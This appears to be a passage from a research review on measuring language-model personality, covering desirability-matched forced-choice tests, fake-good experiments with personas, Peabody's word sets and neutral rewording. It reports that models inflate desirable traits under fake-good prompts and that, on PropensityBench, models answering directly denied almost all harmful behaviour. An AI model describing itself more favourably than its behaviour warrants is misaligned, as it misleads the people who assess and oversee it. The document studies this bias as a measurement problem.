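The last two columns are averages over the six traits, corrected for measurement error. Ratings of the same statements rose by 0.47 when people faked, so the worst-matched forced-choice test was easier to fake than the ratings. Li and colleagues explain that putting good and bad statements next to each other can make their difference more obvious. Someone rating "I often come to work late" on its own might admit to it, but would hesitate to choose it over "I am hardworking".

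Faking didn't increase steadily as matching became looser. Increasing the average gap from 0.37 to 0.86 made almost no difference overall, but increasing it from 0.86 to 1.09 nearly doubled the rise in scores. Each test had only about 300 respondents in the faking stage, and the blocks also differed in ways other than their average gap, so the table can't show exactly where matching becomes too loose.

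Li and colleagues conclude that the two middle versions offer the best compromise, because their scores agree well with honest ratings and are harder to fake than ratings. As a rough guide, they suggest using mixed keys in no more than 30% of blocks. Within those blocks, they would allow a gap of 1 to 1.5 points between desirability values on a five-point scale. Within the other blocks, the gap should be no more than 0.5 points.

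Agreement with ratings is an imperfect standard, however. People may describe themselves a little too favourably even when told to be honest, and a badly matched forced-choice test would have the same bias, so its scores would agree with the ratings partly because both were wrong in the same way. Some of the other results suggest this. Ratings predicted other questionnaire scores better than any of the four forced-choice tests did, but they were no better at predicting outcomes such as education and wages, which depend less on how people like to describe themselves.

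### Randomly drawn pairs

A trait-choice test forces a choice, but it pairs traits at random instead of matching them for desirability. Okada and colleagues warn that desirability can still determine a language model's forced choices unless the test developer matches the statements carefully.

Anderson's likableness values for the 15 trait words given earlier allow a rough estimate of how uneven the pairs are. Li and colleagues' limit of 0.5 on a five-point scale corresponds to 0.75 on Anderson's scale from 0 to 6. Only 29 of the 105 possible pairs are within that limit. "Wise" and "foolish", for example, are almost four points apart.

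The average gap is 1.40 points on Anderson's scale, or 0.93 on a five-point scale. The worst-matched test in Li and colleagues' experiment had an average gap of about 0.73 between two statements, and it was easier to fake than ratings. (This average is two-thirds of the largest gap in each block of three statements, which is the figure in the table.) The 15 words include some of the best and worst on the test's list of 144, so random pairs from the full list may be somewhat closer. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to expect forced choices to make the trait-choice test resistant to desirability.

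Better scoring can't make up for the lack of matching either. The Thurstonian model can separate a statement's appeal from a respondent's trait level because many people answer the same items and each trait has several statements. Li and colleagues had ten statements per trait and over 500 respondents for each test. In a trait-choice test, each trait has only its name and a ranking describes a single model, so no other statements about patience or other respondents can help separate the appeal of "patient" from how patient the model is.

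## Desirability-matched questionnaires given to language models

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) say in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* that they were the first to give language models a forced-choice personality test. (A different group ran the human experiment on matching and mixed keying.) They compared it with a rating version of the same questionnaire, which has 120 statements, 24 for each of the Big Five traits. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

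In the rating version, a model received one statement at a time and rated its similarity to the model's "nature as an AI language model" from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice version, it ranked blocks of three statements about different traits from most to least similar. The researchers arranged the statements into blocks in five different ways, so that each statement was compared with different statements, and showed every block in all six possible orders.

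The researchers matched the statements on desirability only loosely. They had the same six models rate each statement from 1 to 10, took the median rating, and assembled the blocks by hand, allowing gaps of up to two points. That is equivalent to about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, while the human experiment led to a suggested limit of 0.5 for most blocks. The rating question was also vague. The models had to rate the "degree of social desirability" of statements such as "Get stressed out easily" without being told what kind of person, or assistant, the statement described.

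### What changed with forced choices

In both versions, the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness, in the middle on openness, and low on neuroticism and extraversion. With ratings, conscientiousness and agreeableness scored almost the same. With choices, conscientiousness scored clearly higher than agreeableness in most models, and extraversion scored much lower than it had with ratings. Li and colleagues consider the lower extraversion scores more accurate, since language models have no real need for parties or friendships.

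Another possible explanation is the scoring. A trait gains a point when the model ranks one of its statements first and loses a point when the model ranks one last. The signs are reversed for reverse-keyed statements. The scores are therefore ipsative (relative to the model's other traits), and a model that puts diligence, kindness and calmness first has to lose points on extraversion or openness. Its extraversion score could be low even if it would also describe itself as fairly sociable.

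Li and colleagues also report that most models answered more consistently in forced choice than in ratings, but they measured consistency differently in the two formats. For ratings, they compared the average answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed statements. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.33 out of 1, so its two averages differed by about 4.7 points on the seven-point scale. This looks like the directional bias that Meyer and colleagues later found in many models, which forced choice removes. For choices, they checked whether a model kept two statements in the same order when their positions changed. The models scored between 0.78 and 0.93, but random ranking would score about 0.66.

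The study had no fake-good condition and no known profile to compare the scores with. It shows that the format changes a model's apparent personality, but not whether the new scores are less affected by desirability.

### Choosing 30 pairs from 98 statements

Okada and colleagues addressed both problems and matched their statements much more closely. They started with the 100 statements that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated for desirability, and dropped two about voting because people's answers to those depend on politics and eligibility as well as personality. A computer program then chose 30 pairs from the remaining 98, using no statement twice.

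The program worked in two stages. In the first, it found the smallest number m for which 30 suitable pairs existed with

|sA − sB| ≤ m

in every pair, where sA and sB are the desirability values of the two statements. In the second, it kept m at that minimum and chose the set of pairs with the smallest sum of squared gaps. Minimising the total alone could have produced 29 excellent pairs and one with an obvious best answer.

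The pairs also had to meet several conditions, which kept the program from filling the test with whichever traits were easiest to match:

- The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and each of the ten possible combinations of traits had to appear exactly three times. Each trait therefore appeared in 12 pairs.
- Between 40% and 60% of the pairs had to be mixed-keyed.
- Ordinary and reverse-keyed statements each had to make up at least 30% of the statements for every trait.

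The largest gap in the finished test was 0.18 points on the nine-point scale, and the average gap was 0.03. Four of the pairs show what this looks like:

| Statement | Desirability | Paired with | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do things according to a plan (high conscientiousness) | 7.93 | Have a vivid imagination (high openness) | 7.93 |
| Have a sharp tongue (low agreeableness) | 2.58 | Retreat from others (low extraversion) | 2.62 |
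| Don't see things through (low conscientiousness) | 1.52 | Am often down in the dumps (high neuroticism) | 1.50 |
| Believe that others have good intentions (high agreeableness) | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully (high openness) | 7.62 |

The last pair has the largest gap in the test. In the second, a sharp tongue looks about as bad as avoiding people, so a respondent who wants to impress has little reason to prefer either answer.

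### Fifty personas, honest and faking

In December 2025, Okada and colleagues gave the test to nine models: three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models answered as 50 invented personas, which the researchers created by drawing random levels of the Big Five traits, with the traits correlated as they are in people. They described each persona in five sentences, one per trait, using adjectives with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to show the level. They then told the model that it was the respondent and should answer as this person would.

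Each model answered four times as each persona, using two formats under both an honest and a fake-good instruction. In one format, it rated the 60 statements one by one on a seven-point scale. In the other, it compared the 30 pairs on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". The midpoint meant "about the same", so the model could decline to choose, which a trait-choice test doesn't allow.

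The researchers estimated trait scores with item response models, using a Thurstonian model for the pairs. For each persona and trait, they subtracted the honest score from the faked one. Their effect size is:

effect size = average shift across the 50 personas / standard deviation of those shifts

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive effect always means a shift in the desirable direction.

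This measure divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts, so it is larger when personas move by similar amounts. If the average shift is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.6, the effect size is 0.5. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the effect size is 3. Human faking studies usually divide the average rise by the spread of scores between people. When honest and faked scores are equally spread, the two measures agree only if the scores correlate at 0.5. Okada and colleagues describe the models' shifts on ratings as comparable to those of people told to fake, but the comparison is only rough.

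### Results

Nine models and five traits make 45 combinations. With ratings, all 45 scores shifted in the desirable direction, and every shift was significant at the 1% level after correction for the number of tests. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

The other 41 shifts may not have been zero. With 50 personas and this strict correction, an effect size has to reach roughly 0.5 or 0.6 to be significant. Okada and colleagues regard effects up to 0.2 as negligible, those between 0.2 and 0.5 as a reason for caution, and anything larger as unacceptable, so some of the 41 could be large enough to call for caution. But for every model, the overall shift across the five traits combined was much smaller with choices than with ratings, and it typically fell to 0.5 or below.

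A test that measures nothing can also resist faking. If a model answered "about the same" to every pair, its scores would not shift, but they would be useless. The researchers therefore correlated the scores from the honest condition with the profiles they had assigned. They treat a correlation of at least 0.70 as strong, 0.50 to 0.70 as acceptable, and anything lower as insufficient.

Ratings often recovered the profiles better than choices did, but most models' choices still correlated with the profiles at 0.50 or more. That threshold is low, because a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in profiles that the prompt had described in plain words. Okada and colleagues therefore suggest ratings for checking how well a model portrays a persona when there is no incentive to fake, and matched pairs when the answers might be skewed to look good.

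The models differed in how much they still shifted with matched pairs. Those that had shifted most on ratings improved most, although they also had the most room to improve. Model size did not reliably predict how much a model shifted. Larger models sometimes shifted less than smaller ones from the same company, but some small models barely shifted and some large ones shifted measurably in both formats.

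### A shift that matched pairs barely register

Some of the drop from 45 significant shifts to four follows from how the pairs were constructed. The fake-good instruction raised the ratings of all the desirable qualities together. A matched pair can hardly show that rise, because a comparison between two qualities stays the same if both rise equally.

Mixed-keyed pairs should solve this problem, and 12 of the 30 pairs are mixed-keyed, the fewest the researchers' conditions allowed. But all 12 involve neuroticism, the only one of the five traits on which a high score is undesirable. One of them pairs "Respect others", which indicates high agreeableness, with "Remain calm under pressure", which indicates low neuroticism. If low neuroticism is relabeled as high emotional stability, both statements indicate more of a desirable trait, and none of the 30 pairs is mixed-keyed.

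Matching statements closely on desirability tends to rule out truly mixed pairs, as it does in human tests. If every statement were equally strongly connected with its trait, the answers would give no information about a persona's overall level of desirable traits. In practice, the connections vary in strength, so the answers give a little information about that level.

The same limitation could explain much of the loss in recovery. Desirable traits tend to occur together in people, and Okada and colleagues built this tendency into their personas. Given the correlations they used, a test that measured only the differences between a persona's traits, and not their overall level, could recover each trait with a correlation of at most about 0.74, a limit that doesn't apply to ratings.

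The four significant results out of 45 support only the conclusion that the fake-good instruction seldom changed which good qualities a persona claimed over others. They don't show whether the personas were still trying to appear better in general, because the matched test gave them almost no way to do so.

### Assigned personas

The study also tests how models play assigned personas rather than the models' own character. Under the honest instruction, a model playing an anxious and disagreeable person should admit to those traits. Under the fake-good instruction, it has to work out how such a person would try to impress someone. A large shift between the two shows that the model can portray a person who is faking, but it is little evidence of whether the model distorts answers about itself without being told to.

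This design makes sense because nobody knows a model's true profile. Without assigned profiles, Okada and colleagues couldn't have distinguished a test that resists faking from one that pulls every score towards the middle. They also treat questionnaire scores as response tendencies under a standard prompt rather than evidence of inner dispositions. But invented personas probably differ from one another more than real models do, and large differences are easier to recover. So a correlation of 0.50 or more across personas doesn't guarantee that the test could rank nine real assistants correctly.

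A closer test would give a model with no assigned profile the same matched pairs under both the private and the assessment prompts that Popa and colleagues used. Any shift would then at least be in the model's own answers. Researchers would still need some record of the model's behaviour to decide which set of answers was more accurate.

### Unequal amounts of data and shared raters

Each rating questionnaire produced 60 answers, and each forced-choice questionnaire produced 30. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have made the forced-choice questionnaires less able to recover the profiles. It may also have made them look more resistant to faking. Scores based on fewer answers contain more random error, which increases the standard deviation of the shifts and so reduces the effect size. But this can explain only a small part of the result. Even if all the variation in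 shifts between personas were random error, halving the number of answers would lower the effect size by only about 30%.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the desirability ratings used to match the pairs and then took the test themselves. Four of the other seven models came from the same two companies. For a model that would rate the options differently, one option in a pair might still be more desirable. The two sets of ratings agreed almost perfectly, so a large effect seems unlikely, but collecting ratings from the three Claude models would be an easy way to check.

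The raters also never saw the final pairs, so a model might still prefer one of two equally rated statements when they appear side by side, as people sometimes do. One pair is "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully", and a model might well consider fairness more admirable than completing tasks.

### The missing test with unmatched pairs

The switch from ratings to matched pairs made the model compare statements instead of judging each alone, and the statements it compared were almost equally desirable. No model answered pairs that were poorly matched in desirability, so the results can't show how much each of these two changes contributed.

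Matching matters a great deal in people, since badly matched choices can be easier to fake than ratings. It would be easy to test whether matching or the comparison format matters more in language models. Researchers could pair Okada and colleagues' 60 statements at random and repeat the honest and fake-good conditions with the same personas. If the shifts between conditions stayed small, that would mean the comparison format accounts for most of the reduction in faking, whereas a return to larger shifts would point to matching. Random pairing would also produce pairs that remain mixed after neuroticism is relabelled, so the test could detect a general rise in desirable traits. The analysis would need to separate that gain in sensitivity from any increase in faking.

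Asking models to compare situations may help a little, even without matching for desirability. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour from short descriptions of situations, then compared the predictions with what the models did. Direct estimates hardly correlated with behaviour (0.04 on average), while choices between two situations correlated somewhat better (0.22). The gain was clearest on PropensityBench, where models answering directly denied almost all harmful behaviour. A model choosing between two situations doesn't have to state how often it would misbehave.

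However, asking models about AI assistants in general worked nearly as well (0.16). Blandfort and Pawar suspect that the better predictions reflect what the models know about assistants as a group rather than about themselves. A trait-choice test already has any benefit that comes from comparing traits, so its users would most need to know how much matching the traits for desirability adds.

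## Building pairs of trait names matched on desirability

Careful rating cannot make "honest" and "manipulative" a matched pair, because the words differ both in the behaviour they describe and in how much people approve of it. The philosopher R. M. Hare (1952) distinguished describing a strawberry as sweet from evaluating it as good. In *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001) apply this distinction to people and point out that most trait words both describe and evaluate.

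Ordinary opposites usually differ in both what they describe and how desirable they are. For the study reported in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors* (Peabody and Goldberg, 1989), Peabody grouped 571 trait words by meaning. Most groups had a counterpart that was their opposite in both respects. This work produced 57 pairs of opposites, including "honest" and "dishonest".

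A researcher can control for desirability by pairing each word with an unrelated trait that people find about equally desirable, or by adding words that describe the same two behaviours more or less favourably.

### Pairing unrelated traits

On Anderson's likableness scale from 0 to 6, "honest" (5.55) is close to "wise" (5.28), and "deceptive" (1.17) is close to "foolish" (1.40). A model with a strong disposition to honesty should choose "honest" over "wise" more often than other models, and should choose "foolish" over "deceptive". Desirability alone would give a model little reason to favor either trait in a pair.

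These pairs show only which of two virtues the model ranks higher, or which of two faults it would rather have, and not whether it prefers honesty to manipulation. A model that strongly values both honesty and wisdom could give the same answers as one that values neither.

To build such pairs, a researcher should first have people rate how desirable each word is as a description of an AI assistant, since foolishness is probably a worse fault in an assistant than in a friend. The researcher then has to decide how large a gap in desirability to allow within a pair. In the earlier invented example, desirability had a weight of 0.8 in log-odds per point, on a scale from −3 to +3. At that weight, a model equally disposed to both traits would choose the more desirable word 55% of the time if the gap were 0.25 points. The limit suggested for most blocks in human tests, 0.5 on a five-point scale,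 corresponds to 0.75 points here and would raise that figure to 65%.

A limit much below 0.25 would be hard to enforce. If 200 people rate each word with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about 0.25. Two words with identical average ratings could therefore differ by that much in the wider population.

A computer program can then select the pairs, much as Okada and colleagues did with statements. It should avoid pairing near-synonyms such as "logical" and "rational", and use every word equally often so that no word has too much influence. Each pair should appear equally often in both orders, because some models strongly favour one position. It also helps to pair words that are about equally common in English and equally easy to recognise in a reply.

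Finally, new raters should see the two words of each pair together and say which would be better in an AI assistant. If more than about 60% pick the same word, the researcher should break up the pair. With 200 raters, an evenly divided population would produce a majority that large less than 1% of the time. The raters need to be new because a program that searches for the smallest gaps tends to select pairs that seem close only because of errors in the first ratings.

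The results should not be combined into one ranking of the whole list. A matched design never pairs "honest" with "manipulative", but a chain of closely matched words could still connect them. In the earlier invented example, they are 5.0 points apart, a distance that 25 steps of 0.2 points would cover. Each step would add 0.16 to the log-odds. Elo scores add up the steps, so the full desirability effect of 4.0 would return, as if the two words had been paired directly. Separately ranking groups of words with similar desirability, such as virtues and faults, would mostly avoid this.

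### Peabody's sets of four words

In 1967 the psychologist Dean Peabody published a way to separate behaviour from approval without giving up on opposites. As Saucier and colleagues describe it, Peabody chose sets of words that cross the two:

| Behaviour | More favourable word | Less favourable word |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back | cautious | timid |
| Going ahead | bold | rash |

"Cautious" and "bold" are both approving words for different behaviour, and "timid" and "rash" are disapproving words for roughly the same two kinds of behaviour. An ordinary personality scale would run from "cautious" to "rash" or from "bold" to "timid", and would mix the difference in behaviour with the difference in approval. "Thrifty", "stingy", "generous" and "extravagant" form a similar set for spending money.

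Peabody used these sets to study which traits people think go together. After controlling for approval, he repeatedly found two descriptive dimensions. One ran from tight to loose, with "thrifty" and "stingy" at the tight end and "generous" and "extravagant" at the loose end. The other ran from assertive to unassertive, with "bold" and "rash" opposite "cautious" and "timid".

The method also worked for judgments of real groups. In *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, Peabody (1968) had Filipinos and Chinese people living in the Philippines judge both groups, along with Americans and Japanese people, on 14 pairs of scales that separated description from evaluation. The judges tended to agree about what each group was like but disagree about how good it was. Ordinary opposites would have obscured this agreement, since one side may call a group "thrifty" while the other calls it "stingy".

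Around 1970, psychologists often treated approval as the main influence on how people judge personality. In *Evaluative and descriptive aspects in personality perception*, Peabody (1970) re-examined the available data and concluded that descriptive meaning mattered about as much as approval in determining which traits people think go together, and mattered more when two traits were closely related in description.

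Some traits do not fit the matched-pair design. According to Peabody's *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), the original study kept only words whose descriptive and evaluative meanings could be separated. It left out words about achievement and affiliation, which the 1984 study added. Ten undergraduates used 55 scales to judge what 120 traits implied about a person. The scales produced factors that mixed description and approval, so Peabody had to separate the two statistically.

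### Saucier's methods for longer word lists

In 1994, Saucier separated approval from description in two other ways. The covariate method removes the part of each person's ratings that the words' desirability values predict, and analyses the rest. The neutral method uses only words that are neither very good nor very bad. Either would work with a trait-choice test. The covariate method resembles the regression of trait scores on desirability described earlier, and the neutral method would exclude words like "ethical" and "foolish".

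Saucier and colleagues applied the covariate method to 435 English and 430 German adjectives that people had used to describe themselves and others. Before the correction, the strongest pattern in both languages almost entirely reflected approval. How strongly a word fit that pattern correlated with its desirability at 0.93 to 0.97. After the correction, two descriptive dimensions appeared in both languages, and they matched Peabody's after the axes were rotated.

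The researchers then built eight groups of English adjectives, each with an average desirability between 5.04 and 5.27 on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral. The assertive group includes "manipulative", "forceful", "bold" and "shrewd". The researchers balanced each group as a whole, so a very undesirable word can stay if more desirable ones offset it. A trait-choice test could use such groups to compare how often a model picks assertive words over unassertive ones.

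Balancing trait words for approval may also make self-descriptions more accurate. Saucier and colleagues compared the self-ratings of 361 Germans with ratings by an acquaintance. The average correlation was 0.56 for groups of words unrelated to approval, 0.52 for the Big Five traits and 0.44 for general favourability. Correcting for measurement error raised these figures to 0.86, 0.64 and 0.59. But two of the eight balanced groups reached 1.00 after correction, which suggests that the correction raised the correlations too much. The uncorrected advantage over the Big Five is small.

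The tight and loose dimension closely resembles the rankings of frontier models. In the American data, "precise" and "systematic" are among the best markers of the tight end, while "playful", "passionate" and "excitable" are in the loose group. The nine models that Krishna and colleagues tested ranked the first two near the top, and "passionate" and "excitable" near the bottom. This could reflect a preference for controlled behaviour or just for desirable words, since the six best American markers of tightness were all desirable. Desirability would be a less likely explanation if the models also preferred an unfavourable tight word, such as "pedantic", to an unfavourable loose one, such as "impulsive".

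### A worked example with "direct" and "diplomatic"

The list of 144 words that Maiya and colleagues published contains enough material for a set about plain speaking. "Direct" and "diplomatic" are both favourable words for opposite manners, and "blunt" and "indirect" are less favourable words for roughly the same two manners. Suppose a model chooses between them at these invented rates:

| Choice | What differs | Rate | Log-odds |
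|---|---|---|---|
| direct over diplomatic | behaviour | 50% | 0.0 |
| blunt over indirect | behaviour | 69% | 0.8 |
| direct over blunt | approval | 71% | 0.9 |
| diplomatic over indirect | approval | 85% | 1.7 |
| direct over indirect | both | 85% | 1.7 |
| diplomatic over blunt | both | 71% | 0.9 |

In each of the last two rows, the model picks the more favourable word. As a result, it apparently favours plain speaking when the alternative is "indirect" but tact when the alternative is "blunt", which seems contradictory. Random selection often produces pairs like these.

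Averaging the log-odds in the first two rows gives an estimated preference of 0.4 for plain speaking as a behaviour, or a choice rate of about 60%. Averaging the next two gives a much stronger preference of 1.3 for favourable words, or about 79%.

The estimate for behaviour is accurate only if the two plain-speaking words are, taken together, as desirable as the two tactful ones. Otherwise the error is:

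error = g × [(s direct + s blunt) − (s diplomatic + s indirect)] / 2

Here g is the weight on desirability and s is a word's desirability value, as in the formula for trait choices. The words in each pair don't have to match exactly in desirability, because a gap in one pair can offset an opposite gap in the other.

Anderson's raters gave "direct" 3.96 and "blunt" 2.87. Suppose "diplomatic" has the same value as "tactful" (4.94) and "indirect" the same value as "blunt". The words in the two approval comparisons then differ by 1.09 and 2.07 points, and dividing each comparison's log-odds by its gap gives a g of about 0.8 both times. The plain-speaking words total 6.83 and the tactful ones 7.81, so the error is about −0.4 in log-odds. Correcting for it puts the model's lean towards plain speaking at about 0.8, or 69%. "Direct" only tied with "diplomatic" because the higher desirability of "diplomatic"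 offset this lean.

The main advantage of a four-word set is that it lets you compare two words for the same behaviour. To the extent that the behaviour really is the same, this comparison can separate a preference for favourable words from a tendency to have good traits, which a regression over a whole list can't do.

The published list could supply several more sets, although the ratings might show that some of them are badly balanced:

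| One behaviour (favourable, less favourable) | The other behaviour (favourable, less favourable) |
|---|---|
| bold, impulsive | cautious, anxious |
| elaborate, verbose | concise, simplistic |
| confident, arrogant | humble, tentative |

The set about length is especially useful because a researcher can count the words in a reply instead of relying entirely on another model's judgment.

### A set for honesty

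For honesty, a researcher could try "candid" and "tactless" for saying openly what one thinks, and "tactful" and "evasive" for holding it back. These words are not on Maiya and colleagues' list and would have to be added to the test. People would also have to rate how desirable all four traits are in an AI assistant. They might rate "evasive" much lower than "tactless" in a system they consult for information, and the set would then exaggerate the model's preference for candour.

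Even a well-balanced version would measure candour rather than truthfulness. A tactful person can avoid hurting someone without lying, and an evasive person can dodge a question without saying anything false. A model could choose "candid" every time and still lie when that was useful.

A set about lying itself would need a favourable word for deceiving people, and English has few candidates. The most promising word in Saucier and colleagues' assertive group is "shrewd", but a shrewd person may be honest. Peabody and Goldberg, in their account of how people judge the meanings of trait words, group "honest" and "dishonest" with "moral" and "immoral" and "fair" and "unfair". Disapproval seems to be part of what "dishonest" means. Saucier and colleagues accept that some traits probably can't be measured without evaluation, and honesty in the sense of not deceiving people may be one of them.

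### The number of trials

Maiya and colleagues' random pairing produces too few trials per pair for these comparisons. With 10,296 possible pairs, 25,000 trials give each pair an average of 2.4 trials, and about 900 pairs would never appear. The six pairs in the set about plain speaking would have around 15 trials in total.

Estimating a choice rate to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 400 trials when the true rate is near 50%. With randomly selected pairs, it would take about 4.1 million trials to get that many for every pair. A researcher who selects the pairs deliberately can test all six pairs in a four-word set with only 2,400 trials, 200 in each order for each pair. The original budget of 25,000 trials would cover ten such sets.

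The same number of trials would also be enough to test matched pairs of unrelated traits. Putting each of the 144 words in one pair would produce 72 pairs with about 347 trials each, so every word would appear in as many trials as it did in the random design. Giving each word five partners would produce 360 pairs with about 69 trials each, which is too few to conclude much about any one pair but enough to average over a word's partners.

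Existing data can help a little. Among the 15 trait words whose Anderson values appear in the earlier table, seven of the 105 possible pairs differ by no more than 0.25 points. If the full list is similar, one in 15 random trials, or nearly 1,700 of 25,000, already uses a closely matched pair. A researcher could analyse those trials together to see whether a broad pattern, such as the preference for tight over loose words, still appears when the words are closely matched.

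### Remaining problems

A small gap in desirability still matters if desirability affects a model's choices strongly enough. With a weight of 2.4 on desirability instead of 0.8, a model picks the more desirable word 65% of the time when the gap is 0.25 points. Lowering the limit on gaps won't help once the limit falls within the error of the ratings, but balancing the direction of the gaps will. If "honest" is slightly more desirable than half of its partners and slightly less desirable than the other half, the effects largely cancel out when the researcher averages over the pairs.

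When both traits in a pair are faults, a model may refuse to act out either one, or may do so very mildly. When Popa and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to project a ruthless profile, it often gave no valid answer. Models may rarely refuse to be blunt, which is a much less troubling request, but a polite model's bluntness could be hard to recognise. Suppose a model chooses "blunt" over "indirect" 60% of the time, and the judge mistakes 30% of the blunt replies for indirect ones and 5% of the indirect replies for blunt ones. The judge will then name "blunt" in just 44% of trials, so the model will appear to prefer "indirect".

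A researcher can check for this by giving the model one trait at a time and measuring how often the judge identifies it. The same check is important for approval comparisons, where the judge must tell a direct reply from a blunt one. A judge that often confuses them will push the result towards 50%, or towards whichever word it tends to use for plain speaking. The model could instead state its choice on a separate line hidden from the user, which would not disrupt the conversation.

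The most serious problem is that two words used for the same behaviour rarely mean exactly the same thing. A blunt person speaks plainly but also pays little attention to other people's feelings. A considerate model could choose "direct" over "blunt" for that reason, even if it ignored how favourable the words sound, and the approval comparison would count the choice as a preference for favourable words. The same problem affects "cautious" and "timid", since timidity involves fear, and "concise" and "simplistic", since a simplistic answer leaves out something that matters. When the less favourable word also describes worse conduct, the comparison overstates how much approval alone affects the model's choices.

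## Replacing trait names with neutral descriptions

A researcher can avoid the difference in meaning between "direct" and "blunt" by having the model choose between descriptions of behaviour instead, such as "states its main point in the first sentence, even if the user may disagree" and "mentions points of agreement before it disagrees". Neutral descriptions like these specify what someone with the trait does without praising or blaming it. Unlike Peabody's word sets, they don't depend on English having both a favourable and an unfavourable word for the same conduct.

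### Rewording questionnaires for people

Psychologists first tried neutral wording in Big Five questionnaires. In theory the five traits are independent, but people who rate themselves highly on one desirable trait tend to do so on the others. Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009), in *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, examined three questionnaires and traced nearly all of this overlap to a single general factor, which raises or lowers all of a person's scores together. The factor was related to social desirability.

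They then reworded the statements in one questionnaire, which made them much less desirable, and the same five traits still appeared in people's answers. Respondents with low scores for social desirability answered both versions similarly, while those with high scores answered them quite differently. This suggests that the rewording preserved what the statements meant, because a change in meaning should have affected both groups.

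Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, measured the effect in more detail and tested whether untrained people could do the rewording. They gave psychology students 15 minutes to make ten statements more neutral. The instructions suggested replacing a positive adjective with a less positive one, without turning the statement into its opposite. They gave the example of changing "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others".

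The students often failed. Other students rated only 288 of the 607 usable new statements as significantly less desirable than the originals. Each statement had only about a dozen raters, so some real improvements probably went undetected, but writers can't assume a statement is neutral just because they meant it to be.

Bäckström and Björklund drew 99 statements from the successful ones and had 127 people answer them along with the originals. They kept the eight best statements for each trait:

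| Measure | Original wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between people explained by the largest common pattern | 27.8% | 19.8% |
| Average correlation between the five traits | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Average correlation with a self-deception scale | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Average correlation with an impression-management scale | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Reliability of the five scales | 0.70–0.88 | 0.52–0.85 |

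The largest common pattern, which stands in for the general factor, shrank by a little under a third. The next four patterns explained almost as much as before (41.6%, compared with 43.2%), so the rewording mainly reduced what the traits had in common. The fall in the average correlation overstates how much the correlations weakened, because some became negative. The correlation between openness and conscientiousness, for example, went from 0.02 to −0.27. Ignoring the signs, the average fell from 0.27 to about 0.18.

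The new scales still measured roughly the same traits, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.84 between the two versions of each scale. The agreeableness scale deteriorated more than most. Its reliability fell from 0.88 to 0.70, and its statements were the only ones that didn't group together cleanly. Kindness may be hard to describe without implying approval. The example in the instructions changes the meaning, since a need to help others suggests compulsion more than warmth.

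A later experiment makes it more likely that wording causes the general factor. In *Is the general factor of personality based on evaluative responding?*, Bäckström and Björklund (2016) found a robust general factor with ordinary statements and an unreliable one with neutral statements. When they made the neutral statements evaluative again, the factor came back. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues have since built a full neutrally worded questionnaire that captures the same traits as other Big Five questionnaires, with less overlap between the traits.

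Neutral wording doesn't seem to make a questionnaire less useful. In *Value Neutral Items Increase the Theoretical Relevance and Practical Usefulness*, the final report of a project that ended in 2015, Bäckström concludes that reworded questionnaires predicted outcomes as well as ordinary ones. The project also tested whether the reworded questionnaires resisted faking, but those tests gave no clear results and remained unpublished. Faking matters for language models because a model could still infer which description people would admire and choose it for that reason.

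The general factor may also contain something real. Bäckström and Björklund found that it helped predict work performance even after they controlled for the Big Five. However, superiors rated the performance, and they may simply have been impressed by people with a high opinion of themselves. If the factor does reflect how people work, neutral wording removes some accurate information along with the social desirability bias.

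### Loaded and neutral prompts for language models

Researchers have also compared loaded and neutral wording for traits they assigned to language models. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) told every model in a team to be disagreeable and observed how the team worked. The experiment measures how an assigned trait affects behaviour, not which trait a model would choose.

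The loaded prompt described the model as unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic, with "very" before each word. The neutral version described the model as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and as preferring efficiency to diplomacy.

In one task, teams of three wrote software together. Another model classified what they said to each other as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgments. Keluskar and colleagues then calculated the share that wasn't acknowledgment, meaning that the team was still exploring options and not accepting a colleague's contribution:

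| Model | No assigned trait | Neutral wording | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Grok-3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The three models were within 0.02 of each other with loaded words but up to 0.45 apart with neutral wording. Keluskar and colleagues infer that much of the apparent effect of personality prompts is a shared reaction to hostile words, and that the effects of the trait itself differ between models.

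The contrast is less striking than it looks from those two figures. The models were already 0.24 apart before being assigned a trait, so about half of the later spread isn't due to the neutral prompt. The loaded scores are also close to the maximum of 1, which leaves little room for differences. The models also reached those scores in different ways. GPT-4o and Grok-3 began to disagree constantly, while DeepSeek mainly made more suggestions.

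The results for bargaining are easier to interpret. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a product, with about 100 runs for each model and prompt. The figures are the percentage of runs that ended in agreement:

| Model | No assigned trait | Neutral wording | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

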